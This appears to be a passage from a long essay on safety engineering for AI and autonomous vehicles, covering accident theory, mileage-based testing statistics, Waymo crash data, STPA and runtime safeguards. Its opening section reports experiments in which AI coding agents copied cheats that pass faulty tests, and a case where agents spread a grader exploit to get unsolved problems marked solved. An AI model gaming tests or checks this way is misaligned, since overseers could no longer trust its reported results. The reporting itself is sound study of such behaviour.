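The jump from 7 to 94 per cent overstates the effect of seeing a cheat, because the team instructions also included a statement that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. That statement was enough to lead 30 of 68 agents to cheat when working alone. A later experiment isolated the effect of seeing a cheat by varying the number of accepted cheats in the record. Going from none to one raised cheating from 44 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1, and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Terra therefore cheated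 more often than GPT-4.1 when there was no cheat to copy, but less often when there was one. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could have copied an accepted cheat.

Vaid offers two explanations for why agents copy cheats. Agents may treat acceptance as permission, and they copied a cheat less often when the record labelled it "rejected". A cheat also shows them a method that works when every honest solution has failed, and most agents copied even rejected cheats. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated. This resembles Perrow's problem with safeguards, because the automatic check was meant to judge the work but its verdicts also influenced other agents.

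In the largest experiment, Vaid connected 256 agents in each of 12 networks, with one planted cheater, and let each agent see the work of six neighbours. On one programming problem, cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds when the honest agents gave no warnings. On another, no agent copied the cheater. The spread depended on the task as well as on the connections. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test.

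Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but agents have also started cheating unprompted. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes a Google DeepMind account of 100 agents working on 71 mathematical problems. They had correctly solved 37 when one found a flaw in the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes, the trick had spread through a shared library and the agents had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved. Such incidents do not show how strongly agents influence one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that, in one case where agents shared exploits on a message board, the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments avoid that problem by controlling what each agent sees.

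### Rival explanations

Some researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, dispute that complex, tightly coupled systems are bound to have accidents. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous work with few accidents. They credited the habits of these "high-reliability organisations", such as constant attention to possible failures and deference to experienced staff. If they are right, organisations that adopt these habits should have fewer accidents, even with hazardous technology.

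Leveson and colleagues object that these researchers chose organisations for their good records, so their studies cannot show that the habits produced those records. The organisations also used stable technology that they understood almost completely, and an aircraft carrier in peacetime can postpone a risky landing. Few developers of learned systems have both such stable, well-understood technology and the freedom to postpone risky operations.

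Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a control problem, according to the trade magazine Control. She thinks accidents happen when a design fails to keep the interactions between parts within safe limits, and that engineers can often prevent them by removing a hazard or adding slack. Air traffic control, for example, is safe partly because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far apart, leaving time to correct mistakes. Leveson later developed a procedure, STPA, for finding the limits a design needs.

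She and her colleagues also cited accident rates as evidence against Perrow's theory. He classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners seldom crash. He put manufacturing in the safest group, although refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. Perrow admitted that he might have judged some industries' complexity partly from how often they had accidents, which would make the argument circular.

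In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) looks for an earlier cause in how armed forces buy software. Contractors often set the requirements years ahead and let users try the product only when it is too late to change much. If this is the main cause, most accidents should come from problems that somebody could have found and fixed, and early testing with users should reduce the number of accidents.

One of Ding's cases is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The crew believed the aircraft was descending towards them, but it was climbing. In the 1970s an engineer had argued fiercely for a display of how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, but the finished system lacked one. This omission supports Ding's argument. The crew also had little experience of using the system under stress, as high-reliability researchers might expect.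 According to one reconstruction, the computer had given the airliner a new track number and assigned the old one to an American aircraft that was landing, so the crew received accurate data about the wrong aeroplane. This is a very good example of the kind of failure Perrow describes. Ding replies that the software should have alerted the crew to the change, which would make even this a fault of development.

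A single accident rarely settles such a dispute, because investigators can usually find a hidden interaction, an unprepared crew, a missing limit and a poor design decision in the same event. Ding also presents a success, a planning tool for the 2021 Kabul airlift that its developers repaired within 12 hours with help from users. But three accidents and one success cannot show how often each way of developing software leads to accidents, which would require accident rates for many comparable systems.

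The rates that Leveson and colleagues cite are good evidence against Perrow's ranking of industries. They do not refute his narrower claim that some accidents in complex systems will be of kinds nobody foresaw, since such accidents can be rare. Vaid's experiments also favour Leveson's view that designers can limit harmful interactions. When an unlabelled record included one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 cheated after one warning from an honest teammate, and 2 cheated after two warnings. But the warnings named the faulty test, so someone had to notice the fault first.

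## What testing can and cannot show before deployment

The most direct way to measure how often a driverless car fails is to drive it a long way and count the failures. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far a car would have to drive to measure the rate of deaths this way.

### Counting miles without a failure

Suppose that on every mile a car has the same small chance *p* of a fatal crash, whatever happened on the miles before. The chance of one mile without a fatal crash is 1 − *p*, and the chance of *n* such miles in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is very close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. A tester who wants to rule out a failure rate as high as *p* must drive so far that a car with that rate would probably have failed on the way. If the tester accepts a probability *a* that such a car gets through by luck, e^(−*np*) must be no larger than *a*. The shortest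 sufficient test is therefore

*n* = −ln(*a*)/*p*.

For 95 per cent confidence, *a* is 0.05 and −ln(*a*) is almost exactly 3. The car must therefore drive without a failure for about three times the average distance between failures of a car with failure rate *p*. A car with that failure rate would produce such a clean record only one time in twenty, but this does not mean there is a 95 per cent probability that the tested car is safe.

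In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, or one per 92 million. To support a claim that their death rate is no higher, autonomous cars would have to drive about three times that distance, or 275 million miles, without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Reported injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough for the same kind of claim about injuries.

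These are minimum distances, for a car that never fails during the test. If one death occurs, the distance rises to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that a fleet that is 20 per cent safer than human drivers must drive 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating it. That would take the same 100 cars about 500 years.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such calculations rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and offers a method for records with zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection hardly affects the figure of 11 billion miles, because about 99 deaths would occur over that distance, but it matters for much safer cars. Kalra and Paddock's simpler formula, which leaves out the chance that a good car fails the test, implies that 78 million miles would be enough for a car 80 per cent safer than human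 drivers, even though a car that never killed anyone would need 275 million.

Aviation sets a harder target. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that they began their work because some safety-critical systems had to have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. Showing this by the formula takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 34 years for 10,000 copies running continuously. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, took a stricter example, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. With 10,000 copies running, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear, and they noted that cost rarely allows more than ten copies to be tested. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*,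 observed that developers of the most critical software usually do not rigorously demonstrate that it meets its target.

Repairing bugs during the test does not make the method practical. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the flight target after 23 repairs. But each remaining bug would cause failures less often than the one before, and testers would wait about 340,000 years for the last of the 23 to appear.

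Regulators require far less driving. California's rules of April 2026 require a company to drive a light vehicle 50,000 miles with a test driver before it can get a permit to drive without one (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026). Even if the car had no crashes in that distance, the company could rule out only crash rates above about 6,000 per 100 million miles, which is about 30 times the reported rate for human drivers. Meeting the requirement therefore cannot show that a car is as safe as a human driver, though the testing can expose one that is plainly unready.

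### New software and new cities

The formula assumes that *p* stays the same, but a software update can change it. Suppose a fleet completes 275 million miles without a death and the developer then installs a new version. After another 5 million clean miles, the new version's own record rules out only rates above 60 deaths per 100 million miles, or 55 times the human rate. After a small repair to hand-written code, the developer could reasonably argue that the old miles still count because most of the software is the same. That argument is weaker after retraining, since D'Amour and colleagues found that networks with the same test scores can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

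Moving to a new city changes the mix of situations a car meets. A car might fail once in 10 million miles on clear roads and once in 10,000 miles on snow. Where one mile in 100,000 is snowy, snow adds only about 1 per cent to the failure rate, too little for anyone to notice in the totals. In a city where one mile in 20 is snowy, the same car with the same software would fail about 50 times as often.

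*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, defends the calculation as a best case, because a claim that fails even when nothing changes is certainly too optimistic. But it argues that a more realistic question is how much the driving adds to the developer's existing confidence, since nobody would put a car on the road without earlier precautions and tests.

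For example, suppose engineers believe there is a 90 per cent chance that their car is ten times safer than human drivers and a 10 per cent chance that it is only equally safe. A car that is ten times safer has a 90 per cent chance of driving 92 million miles without a death, compared with 37 per cent for a car that is only as safe as human drivers. After such a run, the engineers should be about 96 per cent sure that they have the safer car, with a third of the mileage that Kalra and Paddock required. If they had started out 50 per cent sure, they would now be only about 71 per cent sure. The shortcut is therefore reliable only if the engineers have good reasons for their initial belief.

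### The chance that the next incident is of a new kind

A developer can also use an incident log to estimate the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind. The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a method that estimates this chance as the share of logged incidents whose kind appears exactly once. Here is an invented log of 20 incidents from a small fleet.

| Kind of incident | Times seen |
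|---|---|
| Braked hard for a shadow | 7 |
| Stopped in a cycle lane | 5 |
| Misread a police officer's hand signals | 3 |
| Queued behind a parked lorry | 2 |
| Drove into wet concrete | 1 |
| Followed a funeral procession through a red light | 1 |
| Obeyed a stop sign on an advertisement | 1 |

Three of the 20 incidents are the only ones of their kind, so the estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is 3/20, or 15 per cent. This estimate comes from removing each incident from the log in turn and checking whether the other 19 include one like it. They do for 17 incidents, but not for the ones involving the concrete, the funeral and the advertisement.

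If the fleet has two incidents per million miles, the developer should expect a new kind of incident about every 3.3 million miles. The estimate does not show what the new kind will be or how much harm it will do. It is rough when only three kinds have appeared once, and it assumes that the fleet keeps meeting the same mix of situations. It also depends on how finely the developer sorts incidents. If the developer filed the concrete, the funeral and the advertisement together as "misunderstood the scene", no kind would have appeared only once, and the estimate would fall to zero without the car being any safer.

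Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, uses two examples to show how much the number of kinds of surprise matters. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) imagines a car that meets a dangerous surprise once per million miles. If its developer tested it for a billion miles, the developer would see about 1,000 surprises.

If test vehicles meet 1,000 surprises in 1 billion miles, the benefit of fixing them depends on how many kinds of surprise exist. If there are 100 kinds, each occurring once per 100 million miles, the developer will see each about ten times and can, with luck, fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, nearly all of the 1,000 surprises will be different, and the developer will have seen about 1 per cent of the kinds. Fixing all the kinds seen would lengthen the average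 distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

The two cars have the same failure rate before the repairs, and a billion miles is enough to measure it well. Turing and Good's estimate would distinguish the cars because it depends on the share of failures in the log that are the only one of their kind. That share would be almost zero for the car with 100 kinds of failure and about 99 per cent for the car with 100,000.

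A distribution is heavy-tailed when there are so many different rare events that together they make up a large share of the total. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that if events on real roads follow this pattern, developers might never reach acceptable safety by test-driving vehicles and fixing each failure. Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his 2018 slide, and his figures were assumptions.

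After a run of robotaxi recalls, Koopman (2026) argues more definitely in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that there are, for practical purposes, infinitely many edge cases, because many are new combinations of ordinary things. For example, if a pedestrian rests a hand on a fixed stop sign, a car should go once the person has crossed. But if a construction worker is directing traffic with a stop sign on a loose pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign. A system could be trained on many pictures of people, poles and stop signs without learning the difference.

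### Tests that people design

Simulation lets developers test situations that are too rare or dangerous to wait for on the road. They can run more simulations, or they can use importance sampling, which simulates dangerous cases more often than they really occur and then adjusts the risk estimate to match their real frequency. Suppose another car cuts in sharply on one trip in 10,000. A developer simulates 10,000 trips, puts a cut-in on half of them, and sees 100 crashes, all after cut-ins. Multiplying the 2 per cent crash rate after cut-ins by their real frequency gives an estimated risk of two crashes per million trips. Ordinary sampling of 10,000 trips would have produced about one cut-in and probably no crashes.

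*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-Event Simulation* (O'Kelly et al., 2018) applied this approach to a complete driving system on a simulated motorway. The approach was 2 to 20 times faster than ordinary random simulation and, for each processor used, 10 to 300 times faster than real driving. But the calculated chance of an accident depends on an assumed model of how other traffic behaves, and sampling cannot produce behaviour that the model excludes, such as a driver reversing down a slip road.

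Koopman made the same complaint about simulations and test tracks, that each "only tests things you have thought of". Developers can partly overcome this limit by generating strange inputs automatically. His team fed robot software mixtures of normal and exceptional values, and in one case a joint angle of "infinity" made a robot's arm windmill dangerously. Nobody had to predict that failure, but someone still had to choose which values to disturb and decide which movements counted as unsafe.

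Real crashes are another source of test scenarios. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82 per cent of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software does not repeat the human mistakes that cause fatal crashes, but crashes between human drivers are unlikely to reveal mistakes that only a machine would make.

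### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, close to the distance in Kalra and Paddock's example. The company accumulated those miles by carrying passengers, so most of the evidence came after deployment. Its published rates imply these totals.

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
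|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The intervals account for chance in Waymo's counts but are calculated as if the human figures were exact. If a fleet has three serious crashes, its long-run average over that distance could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8. Even 8.8 is far below 58, so chance cannot credibly explain the whole difference. The difference varied considerably by crash type. Among crashes that set off an airbag, those with other vehicles at junctions were 95 per cent rarer than for human drivers, while front-to-rear crashes were only 41 per cent rarer.

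The totals also provide little evidence about the newest city, Atlanta. Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles there with no serious crashes, which its page lists as a 100 per cent reduction. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 over the same distance, so a fleet no safer than they are would have had a 15 per cent chance of having none. Waymo also combines the results from all its past software versions, because dividing the miles among them would leave too few for each.

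Waymo's safety comparison depends heavily on its human benchmark. Waymo uses police records from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also adjusts the injury figures for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people do not report. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it reflects average driving rather than how well an alert person can drive. Waymo mentions a separate study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its injury claims were 90 per cent lower even compared with the newest human-driven cars.

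In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. They read the crash reports for about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, a rate 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers (interval 60 to 75 per cent). Their rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower.

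In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35 per cent in all reportable crashes, and in Austin Waymo's rate was 3 per cent higher, though this was based on just two crashes. Their San Francisco benchmark was also much lower than Waymo's, at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers across the urban area, against 6.71 in Waymo's figures. Waymo's weighting towards busy districts and its correction for unreported crashes probably account for much of the gap. Waymo's cars did better on injuries against either benchmark, but the size of the reduction depends on which is used, so the exact percentage deserves less trust than the direction.

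Teoh and colleagues had other reservations. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes they studied were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as the reduction in injury crashes. The researchers also had to judge subjectively from reports that were often vague or partly redacted, and they caution that the results may not hold for new locations or other companies. No other company publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, calls the present data inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

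### Strange failures at a low rate

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 in which someone was hurt or an airbag deployed. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and other drivers seemed to have caused most of the rest. The evidence came from Waymo's own reports, but the pattern fits the low rates that Teoh and colleagues found.

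Some of the remaining cases were very odd. A routing error sent a car that was not cleared for freeways onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in a traffic lane just past the entrance. An SUV swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. In Arizona, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, and the car ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes. A developer might well have listed stopping in a dangerous place as a possible failure, but probably would not have thought to include stopping on a passenger's foot.

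A large fleet will keep producing such cases even if it crashes rarely. From the end of March to the end of June 2026, Waymo added about 4 million miles a week. At its average rate, that means two or three injury crashes a week. If 15 per cent were of new kinds, as in the invented log, a new kind would appear every two or three weeks, even with the injury rate still 82 per cent below the human rate. Minor incidents would add more new kinds. Waymo (2026) equated its first 220 million miles with more than 250 human lifetimes of driving, so the fleet would have met a once-in-a-lifetime situation more than 250 times.

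### What the mileage cannot say about deaths

On the roads that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers had about 2.2 fatal crash involvements per 100 million miles. Waymo's cars had none in 50 million miles, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of also having none over that distance.

Human driving would have led to about six deaths over 271 million miles. The California Assembly's June 2026 paper counts two deaths that companies of all kinds had reported to federal regulators since 2021. If both involved Waymo's cars and there were no others, a fleet no safer than human drivers would still have had a 6 per cent chance of two or fewer deaths over the same distance. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result.

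The very low number of serious injuries is indirect evidence that deaths will be rare too, provided that serious crashes are fatal about as often with Waymo's cars as with human drivers. That assumption is plausible for ordinary collisions on city streets, but the comparison leaves out freeways, where higher speeds make crashes deadlier. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also note that Waymo relies on urban roads it has mapped beforehand.

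An average also cannot rule out failures across a whole fleet on the same day. In April 2026, according to Understanding AI, robotaxis from the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. Two months earlier, the company had announced that its cars had driven more than 118 million miles without a driver.

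## How developers limit the harm

Tests miss some failures, so developers also analyse a system before it goes into service, add safeguards that act while it runs, and correct it after incidents. Some of these measures work only against failures that somebody has foreseen. Others limit the harm from a foreseen type of accident whatever its cause, as a seat belt does in a car crash.

### Listing the ways parts can fail

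Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a common way to look for failures during design. According to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), analysts list the functions of each part, then the ways each function can go wrong and the causes and effects of each failure. For example, a brake light should shine when the driver brakes. It might stay dark because the bulb has broken, and the driver behind would react late. A team of experts usually does this work and tries to list every potential failure, according to *FBS Model-based Maintenance Record Accumulation for Failure-Cause Inference in Manufacturing Systems* (2025).

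Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) suits wheel bearings because engineers know how they fail. For a pedestrian recogniser, the team can easily write "misses a pedestrian" but will struggle to list the causes. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, give the example of training data with too few people in yellow clothing. A car trained on that data might not recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person. A team that had not thought of yellow clothing would have no reason to collect more pictures of it.

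In the *STPA Handbook* (2018), Leveson and Thomas object that FMEA also treats accidents as the result of parts that fail, and examines each part separately. One of their counterexamples involves rental cars on Washington State ferries. The rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. The ferries moved the parked cars with their engines off, so the devices disabled them, and ferry service stopped until tow trucks could remove them. The devices had worked as designed, so a list of ways they could break would not have included this problem.

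### Working backwards from the harm

Leveson's alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), begins with the harm and works back to its causes. *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues, 2022) applies it to a simplified automatic braking system. The system uses radar and a camera to estimate the distance and relative speed of the most important object ahead, usually a car but possibly a pedestrian. As the gap shrinks, it warns the driver, then brakes partially in two stages, then brakes fully. It also sends a status signal to the speed controller, which should release the throttle.

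The analysts first choose the losses they want to prevent, in this case injury or death, damage to property, and loss of reputation. They then identify the hazards that could lead to those losses, describing each as a state of the whole car, such as being too close to the object ahead or travelling at an inappropriate speed. Brake failure is a possible cause of a hazard, so they leave it off this list. Finally, they restate each hazard as a constraint that rules it out, such as "the car must always keep a safe distance from the object ahead".

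Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram that shows which parts command which others and what information comes back. In this diagram, the driver is at the top, the braking and speed controllers are in the middle, and the brake pedal and throttle are at the bottom.

They then look for unsafe control actions by considering four ways each command could lead to a hazard. For the braking command, these include the following.

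| Way the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing | The system does not brake although a collision is imminent |
| Given when it should not be | The system brakes although the object ahead is at a safe distance |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The system brakes only after the gap has become too small |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The system releases the brakes while a collision is still imminent |

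Leveson and Thomas maintain that these four categories provably cover every unsafe command, but an analyst may still overlook some situations in which a command would be unsafe. Phantom braking, which Cummings says nobody anticipated, fits the second row of the table. An analyst could have written that row without knowing why a car might brake with no obstacle ahead, and engineers could then have limited how hard or how long the system may brake. Finding the cause would still have required an investigation.

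In the last step, the analysts write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe action or a hazard could occur. In one of Gautham and colleagues' scenarios, the car brakes while the speed controller keeps the throttle open. This could happen because the speed controller has a faulty rule, the status signal arrives late, or the braking system fails to update the signal.

The team simulated the last of these faults. After four seconds the gap had shrunk to 1.9 metres, less than the required 2.4. Well before that, a run-time monitor on the braking controller had detected the fault by checking that the status signal changed whenever the car slowed sharply. Monitors on the speed controller and the communication network detected nothing, because those parts were working properly. In another simulation, an attacker's messages delayed the data from the sensors, and the network monitor was the first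 to detect the problem.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. But Leveson invented the method, and *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) cites research which found it potentially useful for systems with learned components but too slow for rapid development. The paper also notes that developers often lack the expertise to use it. The work also grows quickly. A system with 20 commands has 80 possible unsafe control actions to consider. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes dividing the scenarios for each action into four types, which would make 320 groups of scenarios.

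STPA requires analysts to foresee the losses, the hazards and the commands, but they can describe causes in less detail. For example, a scenario can state that the car's model of the road omits a person, without identifying yellow clothing as the reason. That is enough to justify a second sensor or a lower speed.

### Known and unknown scenarios

A car that fails to detect a worker in yellow may have no broken part. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, so it does not apply to such a failure. The car industry wrote a companion standard, ISO 21448 (2022), for harm caused by incomplete requirements or the technical limits of a system. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes the companion standard's grid of driving scenarios.

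| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A bus waits at a stop in clear weather | Low sun blinds the camera |
| **Unknown** | No example possible | No example possible |

The bottom row is empty because any example written there would already be known. Developers try to shrink both hazardous areas. They change the car so that it can cope with the known hazardous scenarios, and they drive on real roads to find unknown ones, which they can then work on.

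*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can decide when the remaining risk is low enough. Its example, adapted from the standard, is an emergency braking system that brakes when it should not. This must happen no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If people drove 3,000 billion kilometres and caused a million such collisions, they would average one every 3 million kilometres. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, the developer would then need about 9 million kilometres without unintended braking to show with 95 per cent confidence that the system meets this limit.

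The test counts unintended braking from any cause, whether a shadow, a bridge or something nobody has imagined, so developers need not foresee the triggers. They must still have identified unintended braking as a hazard, and each further hazard needs its own calculation. The result holds only for the traffic and software in the test. Betschinske and colleagues assessed several ways to reduce the amount of driving and found that none could fully replace tests on real roads.

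ISO 21448 allows other rationales for accepting a risk. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists several, including the principles that a new system should be at least as good as the one it replaces and that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. Koopman and Widen object to the procedure's underlying assumption that developers can find enough of the hazardous scenarios before release. Developers may be unable to do so if rare hazards are numerous enough to form a heavy tail.

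### Restricting where a system works

A developer can avoid many unknown scenarios by restricting the operational design domain. A car that never drives in snow avoids every failure that snow would have caused, including those nobody has identified. Limiting speed helps in even more situations, because a car at 25 miles per hour has a quarter of the kinetic energy it has at 50 and needs about a quarter of the braking distance, whatever the cause of the emergency. Neither restriction helps a car interpret an unusual event that can occur at low speed in good weather, such as a funeral procession.

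Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, discusses a case where a restriction might have saved a life. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, drove into a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. American investigators found that the system could not identify a crossing lorry. Dobbe suggests that developers should either make such predictable situations detectable or use the vision system only where its errors cannot create a hazard. Keeping the system off roads with crossing traffic would have protected drivers from any crossing vehicle it could not identify, whereas better lorry detection would help only with lorries.

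Restrictions that are too broad can stop a system from operating when it safely could. *When and How Severely* (2026) examined how much sensor noise a driving model could tolerate in six scenarios. A single limit for all six was stricter than necessary in four. The paper proposes a separate limit for each scenario and a cap on the share of severe outcomes. This would let the car operate more often, but it would have to recognise which scenario it was in.

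Somebody must also make sure that the car stays within its domain. A pilot decides whether the weather is good enough to fly, but a driverless car has to judge conditions for itself, as Koopman and Widen point out. It also needs a safe response to abrupt changes, such as heavy rain on a day with a sunny forecast. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions*, suggest warning the operator near the edge of the domain, or making the system work somewhat beyond the conditions it should encounter. They admit that the edge can be hard to detect and that nobody has settled how to validate a domain. Keeping the car within its domain is hardest when the developers have not realised that a condition matters. They may have fitted a sensor to measure rain, but they are unlikely to have set a limit on the number of people wearing yellow.

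### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It brings together the results of analyses and tests so that other people can look for gaps. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, is built around a safety case.

UL 4600 strongly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards. Koopman and Widen explain that carmakers usually reduce the risk from each hazard separately to follow ISO 26262, which does not explicitly require them to calculate the total. Suppose a car has 500 hazards, and each leads to an accident once in 100 million hours. Any one might seem negligible, but together they would cause an accident every 200,000 hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drove ten hours a day would have an accident about every 20 days.

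UL 4600 also contains long lists of prompts about unusual conditions, which help developers think of hazards but cannot cover those its writers missed. To deal with the rest, the standard requires companies to track safety performance indicators after launch. For example, a company might count how often its cars brake hard for no visible reason. If the number was higher than the safety case assumed, the company would know that part of its argument was wrong, even if nobody had been hurt and the cause was unknown. The indicator helps prevent failures only if the company acts on it.

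### Backups with the same weakness

Redundancy, the use of several parts for one job, is the simplest safeguard while a system is running. As with the space shuttle's two seals, how much it helps depends on whether the parts fail independently. Suppose two pedestrian recognisers each miss one person in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same person only once in a million cases. If a tenth of each one's misses come from a cause that affects both, this will happen about once in 10,000 cases, a hundred times as often.

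Two networks trained on the same pictures will share many such causes. If the pictures include too few people in yellow, both networks may miss the construction worker. With a third copy, the networks would probably outvote a sensor that had detected him correctly. D'Amour and colleagues found that different random seeds produce somewhat different errors, so a second copy has some value. Developers gain more by using different training data or a different kind of sensor. Radar, for example, can detect an object ahead without recognising it as a person.

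Even a different sensor is useless if software later discards its results, as happened when the Cruise car hit the articulated bus. Backups can also lose power when the part they protect fails. Leveson and Thomas describe a 2013 aircraft battery malfunction in which fans and valves should have cleared the smoke, but the malfunction had also cut power to the unit that controlled the valves. Designers who rely on redundancy have to foresee what could disable several parts at once, though they don't need to list the ways each part might fail.

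### Alarms for unfamiliar inputs

Developers can train a detector to flag inputs that differ from the training data, rather than list strange situations. One method reduces each camera image to a list of numbers summarising its content, and raises an alarm if the list is far from those of all the training images. Another runs several models and raises an alarm when their outputs differ.

These detectors have a serious problem with false alarms, because unfamiliar situations are rare. Suppose one situation in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95 per cent of these but also gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of familiar situations. In a million situations, it would catch 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and give 9,999 false alarms.

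| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Familiar | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are correct, or about one in 100. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector would have to limit false alarms to about one in every 10,500 familiar situations. The share of correct alarms also depends on where the car drives. In a new city where one situation in 100 was unfamiliar, about half of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

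A detector with many false alarms is best used to trigger a mild response. If the car assesses a new situation every ten seconds, it will have a false alarm about every 17 minutes. Passengers might not notice if it slowed slightly and left more room each time, but they would not accept a taxi that stopped in traffic that often. The alarms would also be of little use to a human backup, who would find nothing wrong in 99 cases out of 100.

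The figure of 95 per cent is also uncertain, because developers can measure it only on unfamiliar inputs they have collected, and other inputs may be harder to detect. Hein and colleagues' remedy for overconfidence, for example, worked much better on some unfamiliar pictures than on others. Detectors of this kind catch some unforeseen failures, but nobody can be sure what share they will catch.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

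In the Simplex pattern, engineers pair a complex controller with a simple one that they can verify thoroughly, and add a switch between them. The complex controller drives as long as the simple one could still bring the car to safety. Just before that limit is reached, the switch gives control to the simple one. Engineers using this pattern do not try to predict how the complex controller will fail.

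Consider a car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. Its simple controller can only brake, at 6 metres per second squared. The braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration:

20² / (2 × 6) ≈ 33 metres.

A delay of half a second before the brakes act adds 10 metres, which brings the stopping distance to 43 metres. If the switch checks the gap ten times a second, the car can travel another 2 metres before the next check. The simple controller should take over at about 46 metres, which leaves a small margin. Until then, the complex controller could be a neural network that nobody understands. Even if it made the car accelerate towards the obstacle, the car would still stop in time.

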